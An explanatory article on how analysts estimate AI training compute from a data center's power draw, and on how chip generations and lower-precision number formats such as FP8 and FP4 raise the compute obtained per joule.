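# How chip generations and lower numerical precision change the training compute behind a megawatt

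## How a power reading becomes an estimate of training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Most of it goes into the training run, which lasts weeks or months. During the run, a program repeatedly shows the model large amounts of data, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts its internal numbers. Compute has been a major driver of progress in AI, so governments and researchers want to know how much of it a company or country can use. Developers often don't disclose the figure, but a data center's electricity supply is harder to conceal, so analysts use it to estimate compute.

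Almost all of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix calculations of AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that the chip stores in a binary form of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and its peak rate is the highest speed it can reach. NVIDIA's H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Large training runs need many chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 1,200 years at its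 peak rate.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. FLOP/s per watt is therefore the same quantity as FLOP per joule, because the seconds cancel. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s while drawing 1,000 watts performs 10^12 FLOP per joule.

An outside observer starts from power because the equipment that supplies and cools a large site is hard to hide. A developer can keep its code, data and chip orders secret, but the site still needs cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which appear in satellite images and local permits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes a similar case for compute in general, arguing that frontier AI requires it and that the hardware is physical, detectable and measurable. Metering the supply can also show what sort of work a site is doing. In *Detecting AI Training in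 Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to identify training runs from facility-level readings without trusting the operator.

### The formula

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the calculation for someone who can count the chips. Training compute is the number of GPUs, times the peak FLOP/s of each, times the duration, times the share of the peak that the run achieves. An observer with only a power figure has no chip count, but can get around the gap. Power divided by power per chip gives the number of chips. Multiply that by the peak rate of each chip, and the result is the same as power times peak FLOP per joule. Hence:

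**Training FLOP = facility power ÷ PUE × peak FLOP per joule × utilization × seconds**

Dividing by PUE (power usage effectiveness) removes the electricity that never reaches the computing equipment. "Peak FLOP per joule" is the installed equipment's peak rate in the number format the run uses, divided by the power the equipment draws at full load. Outsiders can learn much more about some of these terms than others.

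Facility power is the easiest quantity to observe. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the usual method, which is to find the site, count the cooling units and their fans in high-resolution images, and convert the count into megawatts with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For one building at Google's Omaha site, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They expect 80% of their estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

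The fans indicate a site's capacity, the most power it can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) notes that real-time power measurements are typically unavailable months or years after a run, which is why many energy estimates multiply the chips' rated maximum power by the hours of training. Peak FLOP per joule is a full-load figure, so the formula should pair it with full-load power. An analyst who enters average metered power and a utilization that already allows for stoppages deducts the same idle hours twice.

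**PUE** is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. The ideal value is 1, and the excess goes mostly to cooling and power conversion losses. Outsiders usually have to assume a value, but the plausible range is narrow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.10 for AI data centers in 2025. Epoch's default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, partly because it compares capacities rather than yearly averages, and cooling uses the most power on hot days. Using 1.4 instead of 1.1 lowers the final estimate by about a fifth.

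Anyone with a meter on the site can measure the run's duration in **seconds**, if the run leaves a recognizable trace in the readings. Without a meter, the observer has to assume a typical duration. The Joint Research Centre reports that leading runs usually last two to four months, which leaves the duration uncertain by a factor of two.

**Utilization** is the share of the peak rate that a run turns into useful model arithmetic. Accelerators are idle much of the time, until data arrives from memory or an earlier step finishes. The Joint Research Centre puts the typical range for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips also often discard intermediate results to save memory and then recalculate them, which doesn't count as useful arithmetic. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOPs, which the mathematics of the model requires, from hardware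 FLOPs, which the chips execute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the gap with a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

An observer can't determine utilization from a photograph. Operators can measure it from counters inside the chips, as *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) does, but that requires access to the machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that training runs already commonly reach about 50%. Because utilization can't exceed 100%, an observer who assumes 50% will underestimate it by at most a factor of two.

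### What the peak term hides

Peak FLOP per joule has no similarly useful upper limit. It depends on the chip generation and on how many bits the run uses for each number, neither of which is visible from outside the building.

Epoch's analysts sometimes know from company statements which chips a site uses. Otherwise they infer this from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, they would assume a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. These are reasonable guesses, but they are less reliable when the owner is secretive or the tenant is unknown.

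The number format is harder still. Training began on 32-bit numbers and has moved to shorter ones, because a chip can process short numbers faster. Three formats matter most here:

- BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, and keeps the wide range of a 32-bit number while giving up much of its fine detail.
- FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, which halves the memory it occupies.
- FP4 stores each number in 4 bits, enough for only 16 distinct patterns.

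Each halving typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware, according to the Joint Research Centre. The H100 bears this out: Epoch's figure for its 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit rate. (Both are rates for dense arithmetic. NVIDIA normally advertises numbers twice as high, which apply only when half the values in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern, and an analyst who copies them by mistake doubles the estimate.)

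Sources disagree about which numerical format an observer should assume. Epoch uses the 8-bit peak because it believes most frontier training now runs in 8 bits. The Joint Research Centre describes 16 bits as the industry standard, "at least publicly", with 8 bits showing promise. Pilz and colleagues base their trends on 16-bit rates and note that developers usually do not report the format. Epoch's assumption is probably the better one for a new site, but the choice between 8 and 16 bits changes the estimate by a factor of two.

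The number format also has to match the one used to calculate utilization. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates utilization against a chip's BF16 peak. Multiplying such a percentage by the FP8 peak will overstate the compute twofold.

Better metering would not remove the difficulty. Baker and colleagues write the calculation in a more general form, in which an inspector multiplies the power draw at each moment by the chips' efficiency at that moment and adds up the results over time:

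Total operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt

A meter measures the power P(t) directly but not the efficiency, which depends on the bit-width of the operations, the traffic between chip and memory, the clock speed and the cooling. Raising the clock speed, for instance, increases operations in proportion but power non-linearly. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could model all this with small error bars for any given workload. They suggest that an inspector who doesn't know the workload may end up with only a "menu of options", a list of different amounts of work that would all fit the same readings. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data center, but then the inspector must estimate and subtract the consumption of everything that is not an accelerator. Measuring each chip avoids the error in that estimate but requires altering the servers and installing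 thousands of sensors.

### The same meter reading, four times the compute

A worked example shows how much hangs on the peak term. All the numbers in it are invented and round. Take a site that draws 100 MW, and suppose that each accelerator accounts for 1 kW "all-in", meaning the chip plus its share of the servers, network and cooling. The site then holds 100,000 chips. Each has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the run achieves 40% of that, and it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

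100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The formula gives the same result. With a PUE of 1.25, 80 MW of the 100 MW reaches the computing equipment. That is 800 watts per chip, and the equipment performs 1.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If hardware that performs four times as many FLOP per joule replaced this equipment and nothing else changed, the estimate of training compute would be four times as high.

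| Term | Original equipment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 1.25 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% |
| Duration | 100 days | 100 days |
| Electricity used | 240 GWh | 240 GWh |
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The electricity bill and the cooling towers stay the same. A fourfold gain is plausible. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit FLOP/s per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved by 1.34 times a year, which doubles it in less than two and a half years, and moving from 16 to 8 bits could double the figure again. However, the table assumes that utilization stays at 40% on the faster hardware, which is optimistic.

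Real sites suggest that the example gives the right order of magnitude but assumes slightly too little power per chip. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, the example site would hold about 67,000 chips and its first run would use 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For comparison, Epoch's table of training runs lists xAI's Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 110 MW.

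Two models in the same table drew similar power in training but used very different amounts of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 drew 19 MW and Llama 3.1 405B drew 22 MW, about 16% more. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the Llama model 3.8 × 10^25, about 80% more. Most of the difference in compute comes from the chips. GPT-4 reportedly ran on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, while the Llama model ran on 16,384 of the newer H100s. Meta's cluster had fewer chips but about twice the peak rate of OpenAI's. Differences in duration and utilization account for the rest.

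A single site can change in the same way over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page updated in September 2026, estimates that the data center has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of power for computing. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. The projection depends on a guess about which chips Google will install, but if it is right, compute will grow by a factor of four and a half while power grows by two-thirds.

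## Why each chip generation does more work per joule

New chips would raise the compute at a site like Omaha mainly because they use less energy per operation. Part of that saving comes from shorter number formats. The rest, which chips achieve even when the format stays at 16 bits, comes from transistors that take less energy to switch, instructions that each do more arithmetic, shorter wires, and memory that sits closer to the processor. Some of these gains have nearly run out, so past improvement is a poor guide to the next few years.

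### Smaller transistors, and a voltage that stopped falling

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes is roughly

E ≈ C × V²

where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. A smaller transistor has a smaller capacitance. For decades manufacturers also lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, and the two savings multiplied. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame work through the ideal case, which engineers call Dennard scaling. If all dimensions and the voltage shrink by a factor S, capacitance falls by S and the square of the voltage by S², so energy falls by S³. A typical new manufacturing process shrank dimensions by about 1.4 times, which cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 2.8.

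Voltage then stopped falling as transistors shrank. Transistors need a certain voltage to switch cleanly, and if designers lower the switching threshold too far, current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) says this becomes difficult at about 1 volt and dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007. At a constant voltage, a 1.4-fold shrink cuts energy per operation by a factor of 1.4 at best. A conference speaker quoted by insideHPC gave figures close to the theory, saying that each generation used to improve performance per watt by 2.8 times and now improves it by about 1.3 times.

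Designers can still trade speed for energy. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described a small test chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Lowering the voltage from the top of that range to the bottom cuts V² by a factor of five but slows the clock from 1,760 MHz to 152 MHz. A chip with many slow arithmetic units can therefore do the same work with less energy than a chip with a few fast ones, if the buyer will pay for the extra silicon.

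### One instruction, many multiplications

In a 2014 lecture, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz argued that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing. *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) includes estimates of the energy used by basic operations, which chip designers have quoted ever since. The estimates are for a 45-nanometer manufacturing process from the late 2000s and are given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

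| Operation at 45 nm | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small memory on the chip (8 KB SRAM) | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from external memory (DRAM) | 640 |

Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, repeated an enormous number of times. In 16 bits, that pair of operations used 1.5 pJ on this old process. A chip that used energy only for arithmetic would therefore have achieved about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, almost as much as an entire H100 achieves today. Actual chips of the time did far worse because they used most of their energy for other things.

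One of those things was handling instructions. Before a processor can multiply anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this at 30 pJ on the 45 nm process, or 20 times the cost of the arithmetic if each instruction does a single multiply-and-add. The remedy is to do more per instruction. An instruction that multiplies and sums four pairs of numbers does 6 pJ of arithmetic for the same 30 pJ of overhead. NVIDIA's tensor cores, which arrived with the V100 in 2017, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. One of their 16-bit instructions does 110 pJ of arithmetic, equivalent to about 70 multiply-and-add pairs, and the overhead is still 30 pJ. The total cost of each pair falls from 31.5 pJ to about 1.9 pJ, a factor of 16. (Dally's slide gives the remaining overhead as 22%, which appears to be its share of the total. Relative to the arithmetic it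 is 27%.)

The V100 shows the effect within a single chip. Epoch AI lists the chip's 16-bit peak as 31 trillion FLOP/s on ordinary units and about 120 trillion on tensor cores.

Google took the idea further in its TPUs, which use a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that each pass their numbers to a neighbor so the chip doesn't have to fetch them again. Jouppi (2025) said in *Architectures for the AI Era* that a 256 by 256 grid reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per calculation by more than a factor of 10.

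Chip designers can't repeat this gain, because once overhead is down to 30 pJ out of 140, removing the rest would save only about a fifth of the energy.

### Shorter wires and closer memory

The last row of Horowitz's table shows the larger problem, which is that reading a number from external memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Distance explains much of this, because wires have capacitance too, and the chip has to charge them to send a signal. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), an Epoch AI paper, collects more recent figures. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 pJ, sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6 pJ, and fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 pJ, as much energy as about 500 operations.

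Accelerators can tolerate this only because matrix multiplication reuses the same numbers. Suppose a chip loads two square blocks, each b numbers wide, and multiplies them. It fetches 2b² numbers and performs about 2b³ operations, or b for every number fetched. Fetching therefore uses 80/b pJ per operation. With blocks 128 wide, that is about 0.6 pJ, still four times the energy of the operation itself. The blocks have to be more than 500 wide before the arithmetic uses more energy than the fetching. More on-chip memory allows larger blocks, which is one reason designers give it so much area. TechInsights' *TPUv4 Adds Large On-Chip Memory* attributes the lower power of Google's fourth-generation TPU to that memory and a newer manufacturing process.

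Data also has to move around within the chip. Epoch AI models the energy as

E = capacitance per unit length × wire length × number of wires × V²

so halving the length of a wire halves its cost. The gap between near and far is large. Dally gives 5 pJ to read a 32-bit word from a small memory beside the arithmetic units, 50 pJ from a larger one elsewhere on the chip and 640 pJ from outside it.

Outside the chip, the improvement came from packaging. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted next to the processor in the same package, so signals travel millimeters rather than centimeters across a circuit board. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, by Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues at Google (2021), measures the benefit by updating Horowitz's figures to a 7 nm process. According to a summary by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the average improvement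 over 45 nm was 2.6 times, but external memory improved by 6.3 times. On-chip memory improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times. The blogger kevins981 (2021), in *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, also lists gains of 2.1 to 3.2 times for multipliers and less than 2 times for wires.

Those gains are small for more than a decade of manufacturing progress. If Dennard scaling had continued and process names still described real dimensions, which they no longer do, going from 45 nm to 7 nm would have cut energy more than 250-fold. The energy used for arithmetic has also fallen faster than the energy used to move data, so data movement takes a growing share of the total. At 0.15 pJ per operation, arithmetic would account for only about a fifth of an H100's rated power at its 16-bit peak.

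### NVIDIA's account of its own gains

In his 2023 talk, Dally broke down a thousandfold increase in the speed of NVIDIA's chips since 2012. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the breakdown to the B200 and added a figure for energy efficiency.

| Source of gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
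| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | not listed | 2× |
| Total speed, as stated | 1,000× | 5,000× |
| Total efficiency, as stated | not given | 1,250× |

These figures describe the peak speed of a single chip at inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. They also include the doubling from sparsity, which NVIDIA's advertised peaks assume and which requires half the values to be zero. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) say in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that programmers "basically ignored" sparsity because it made models less accurate.

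If speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, each chip now draws about four times as much power as it did in 2012. Dividing the efficiency gain by the factors for number format and sparsity leaves a gain of about 20-fold over 12 years, or 28% a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each factor affects energy as much as it affects speed.

Manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3 in those 12 years, or less than 10% a year. Most of the rest came from complex instructions. Dally credits these with a factor of 12.5 in both years, so on his figures the B200 added nothing to the gain the H100 already had.

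### The generations compared at 16 bits

The table below divides each chip's dense 16-bit peak by its rated power. Release years and most of the peaks come from Epoch AI. The figures for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, come from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, which labels them preliminary.

| Chip | Release | Rated power (W) | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
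| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 300* | 125 | 0.42 × 10^12 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 400* | 312 | 0.78 × 10^12 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 700 | 989 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 1,000† | 2,200 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 1,400† | 2,500 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300‡ | 4,000 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | missing | 275 | – |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | missing | 460 | – |
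| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | missing | 920 | – |

\* This is the usual rating for the server-module version. Plug-in cards draw less.
† Chu and colleagues give 1,000–1,400 W for the Blackwell generation, which includes both chips. The table uses the bottom of the range for the B200 and the top for the B300.
‡ This figure depends on the power setting.

Rated power is the least reliable column. It is normally the chip's thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling system has to remove. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) warns that a chip's peak draw can exceed this figure, its average draw is lower, and manufacturers build in different safety margins.

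Rubin, for example, has no single power rating. NVIDIA's datasheet doesn't list one, although some of its performance comparisons assume 1,800 W per chip. According to Chu and colleagues, operators can choose between two standard settings: 1,800 W, which NVIDIA considers the most efficient, and 2,300 W, which is the fastest. The higher setting raises a whole rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Operators can also cap power at a lower level, as several large companies did with earlier generations because they were short of power.

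Google's chips lack comparable ratings. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* uses estimates to fill gaps in its table of TPU specifications. Google Cloud instead reports carbon emissions per operation, which improved by a factor of 1.2 from TPU v4 to v5p and 3.7 from v5p to Ironwood, the seventh generation. Those ratios can't stand in for gains in FLOP per joule because they include manufacturing emissions and count the operations that Google's machines actually performed, so better utilization raises them too.

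### Three published trends, and what happened next

Researchers have published three estimates of how fast efficiency improves, and they range from 26% to 40% a year.

| Source | Sample | What it divides | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit peak by rated chip power | Doubles every 3.0 years (26% a year) |
| Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 16-bit matrix peak by chip power | Doubles every 2 years (40% a year) |
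| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | 57 AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit peak by facility power | 34% a year |

Much of the difference between the two Epoch AI results comes from the arithmetic they measure. The 2023 study measured 32-bit operations on a chip's ordinary units, so it missed the gain from tensor cores. Designers were also giving a growing share of the chip to 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI found that accelerators using it averaged about 8 times their 32-bit speed, but the H100 reached 15 times. A trend based on 16-bit matrix operations therefore rises faster than one based on 32-bit operations, even for the same chips.

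The choice of chips also matters. Rahman looked at the most efficient chips, which need not be ones that anyone would use for a large training run. Meta's MTIA was the most efficient in his data, at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, but its peak speed is less than a fifth of the H100's.

Pilz and colleagues measured complete systems, including the servers, network and cooling. They included only machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Efficiency jumped each time a new chip came into use, while better cooling and power conversion added less than 5% a year. Their 90% confidence interval for annual efficiency growth is 25% to 43%, which includes both Epoch AI estimates. The choice of dates probably matters too. The V100 and H100 were released about five years apart, so the 3.4-fold gain between them is 26% a year. But V100 systems still dominated in 2019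 and H100 systems were spreading by 2023, and over those four years the same gain is about 36% a year.

All three trends end before Blackwell chips were in wide use. Epoch AI said in October 2024 that Blackwell might be more efficient than earlier chips, depending on its power consumption. The B200, one of the first Blackwell chips, does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100. That gain is roughly on trend if we use Epoch AI's release dates, which are 18 months apart. But Epoch AI dates the B200 from its announcement, and customers received it later, so the true rate of improvement was probably lower.

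Efficiency at 16 bits then stopped improving. On these ratings, the B300 is less efficient than the B200, and Rubin only matches the B200 at its more efficient setting. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, peak FLOP per joule rose from 1.4 × 10^12 to 2.2 × 10^12, or about 12% a year. That is close to the gain from manufacturing alone in Dally's figures. The trend of Pilz and colleagues would have given 4.5 × 10^12, Rahman's 5.4 × 10^12, and the 32-bit trend, the slowest of the three, 3.6 × 10^12.

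Epoch AI estimates that chips' 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year over the long run. Rubin's peak is four times the H100's, slightly ahead of that trend, but it reaches that speed by drawing more than two and a half times the H100's power.

The smaller gain in 16-bit arithmetic looks like a design decision rather than a physical limit. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic but kept the 16-bit width the same as in Blackwell, because it expects most work to move to the shorter formats. The 16-bit rate rose only by a factor of 1.6, from more units and a faster clock. Gains in 32-bit arithmetic had lagged in the same way a few years earlier, when designers turned their attention to 16-bit.

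Memory may account for some of the extra power. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, Rubin can move 22 trillion bytes per second to and from its memory, more than six times as much as the H100. At 5 pJ per bit, that would take 880 W, nearly half of the lower power setting. The true figure is probably smaller, since newer memory should use less energy per bit and training doesn't always need the full rate. A 16-bit run might also draw less than the rated power, which has to cover the chip's most demanding work. If so, the table understates Rubin's efficiency.

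The gain is larger when measured across whole sites. NVIDIA says that a 100 MW data center built to its own design can hold 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Pilz and colleagues' estimates for xAI's Colossus, which uses H100s and the similar H200, work out at 0.67 × 10^12. The site-level gain is therefore 2.4 times, of which the chips account for a factor of 1.6. The rest comes from the power that each site needs beyond its chips. NVIDIA allows 2.5 kW in total for an 1,800 W chip, while Colossus needed about 1.5 kW for a 700 W one. The comparison is loose, because NVIDIA's number describes a design it wants to sell and the Colossus number is an outside estimate. NVIDIA appears to have assumed the 1,800 W setting, since 40,000 chips at 2,300 W would use 92 of the 100 MW by themselves.

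## Why shorter numbers cost less energy

Shorter numbers save energy even when the transistors don't improve, which is why NVIDIA could let 16-bit efficiency stall in Rubin. A 4-bit number takes a quarter as much energy to move as a 16-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is much smaller. The chip still adds up the products in longer numbers, which reduces the total saving.

### How a chip stores a number

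A floating-point number has three fields. The sign bit marks it as positive or negative, the exponent sets its power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits after the binary point. If S, E and M are the contents of the three fields, and the mantissa is m bits wide, the value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M ÷ 2^m)

Each format has a constant bias, which allows negative exponents. The chip doesn't store the leading 1, which engineers call the hidden bit, because it is the same for every number. But when E is zero, the hidden bit becomes 0 and the exponent becomes 1 − bias, so the format can also represent zero and a few very small values.

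Exponent bits provide range and mantissa bits provide precision, so the designer of a short format has to give up some of each. The format's name gives the number of bits of each kind. E4M3, for example, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. In this format, the pattern 0 1000 100 has E = 8 and M = 4. The bias is 7, so the value is 2^(8 − 7) × (1 + 4/8) = 2 × 1.5 = 3.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Smallest positive value | Largest value | Multiplier grid |
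|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 10^−38* | about 3 × 10^38 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 10^−38* | about 3 × 10^38 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.000015 | 57,344 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.002 | 448 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

\* This is the smallest value that keeps its hidden bit.

Google designed BF16 for its TPUs by keeping all eight of FP32's exponent bits and cutting the mantissa from 23 bits to 7. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that Google did this because neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa. Eight bits are too few to give one format both wide range and fine precision, so the industry standard, *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), defines two formats. E5M2 spans 32 doublings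 in size, while E4M3 spans 18 but has steps half as large.

FP4 is so short that all its values fit in one row:

| Bits after the sign | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The sign bit adds the negative values. The 16 patterns give only 15 distinct values, because zero appears twice. Storing 5 means rounding it to 4 or 6, an error of 20% either way.

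### What shrinks and what doesn't

A chip multiplies two mantissas by something like long multiplication, combining every bit of one with every bit of the other and adding up the rows. The circuit therefore grows with the square of the mantissa's width, as Wang and Kanwar point out. They say a BF16 multiplier is about an eighth of the size of an FP32 one. The width includes the hidden bit, so *The AetherFloat Family* (2026), a proposal for a rival 8-bit format, gives E4M3 a 4 × 4 grid. The last column of the table of formats shows each format's grid. The grid shrinks by a factor of four from BF16 to E4M3, and by another factor of four from E4M3 to FP4.

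Real multipliers save a little less energy than the square rule predicts. In Horowitz's measurements, a 32-bit multiplication took 3.4 times as much energy as a 16-bit one. The rule predicts 4.8 times for the 16-bit format used then, which had a longer mantissa than BF16. Part of the circuit handles exponents, which the chip only has to add, not multiply.

The energy used to move data is proportional to the number of bits moved. Fetching a number from external memory takes 80 pJ in BF16, 40 pJ in FP8 and 20 pJ in FP4. Shorter numbers also bring a second, smaller saving because larger blocks of them fit in on-chip memory. If the numbers are half as long, a square block in the same memory can be about 1.4 times as wide, and the two savings together cut the energy spent on fetching by a factor of about 2.8 per operation.

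Addition is harder to do with short numbers than multiplication is. Each result of a matrix multiplication is the sum of many products, often thousands, and the sum needs more bits than the inputs. The largest product of two FP4 numbers is 36, six times the largest value FP4 can hold. The sum also needs enough digits that adding a small product still changes it when the total is large. Google's TPUs multiply in BF16 and add in FP32, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips add in FP32 even when the inputs are in FP4.

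Floating-point addition is also inefficient because the circuit has to shift one number until the exponents match, add the two, then shift the result back into standard form, all at the width of the sum. In *MIAO*, Wong, Rakela and colleagues (2026) simulated inference chips that take inputs of 4, 6 or 8 bits and add in BF16. Accumulation, the running addition, took up more than half the area of each arithmetic unit and as much as 54% of its energy. At that share, even eliminating the energy used for multiplication would cut the unit's consumption by less than half. Adding in FP32 would presumably increase accumulation's share.

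Chip designers can reduce the energy used for addition. Wong and colleagues used narrower circuits for the early additions, where the sums are still small, than for the later ones. They estimated that this cut the whole accelerator's energy per operation by 24% to 36%. The models' predictions became slightly worse. These results were for inference, and training may tolerate the narrower circuits less well.

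In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) modeled a matrix unit in different formats at the same speed. They estimated that a 4-bit version used 0.55 times the energy and 0.54 times the area of an 8-bit one. So halving the width roughly halves the unit's energy, even though the multiplier grid shrinks to a quarter of its size.

Energy use depends on a number's format as well as its width. In the same model, a unit for 8-bit integers used 37% less energy than one for FP8, because integers have no exponents to align. Chen and colleagues think chipmakers should use integers more.

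Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, because twice as many fit in the same hardware. *MFSA* (2026), a design for a matrix unit that handles many formats, packs several short numbers into the wires and circuits built for one long number. A designer could use the shrinking multiplier to more than double the speed, but the chip would then have to deliver more bits per second to keep the unit busy. Chen and colleagues therefore set 4-bit speed at twice 8-bit speed in their model.

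### Block scaling

FP4 covers only magnitudes from 0.5 to 6, and the numbers in a neural network can be thousands of times smaller or larger. The remedy is block scaling, in which a group of neighboring numbers shares a scale factor that brings them all into range:

1. Divide the data into blocks of consecutive numbers.
2. Find the largest magnitude in each block.
3. Choose a scale factor that puts this largest number near the top of the FP4 range.
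4. Divide every number in the block by the scale factor and round it to the nearest FP4 value.
5. Store the rounded values together with the scale factor.

To multiply two blocks, the chip multiplies and adds the FP4 values as they are, then multiplies the sum by both scale factors, so it doesn't have to undo the scaling for each number. This adds a few operations per block, which use little energy when spread over 16 or 32 products.

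The two main 4-bit formats differ in block size and in how they store scale factors. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines MXFP4, an open standard written by people from NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft and four other companies. Its blocks hold 32 numbers, and its scale factors are 8-bit powers of two. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format. Its blocks hold 16 numbers, and it stores each scale factor in E4M3, which has eight steps between one power of two and the next.

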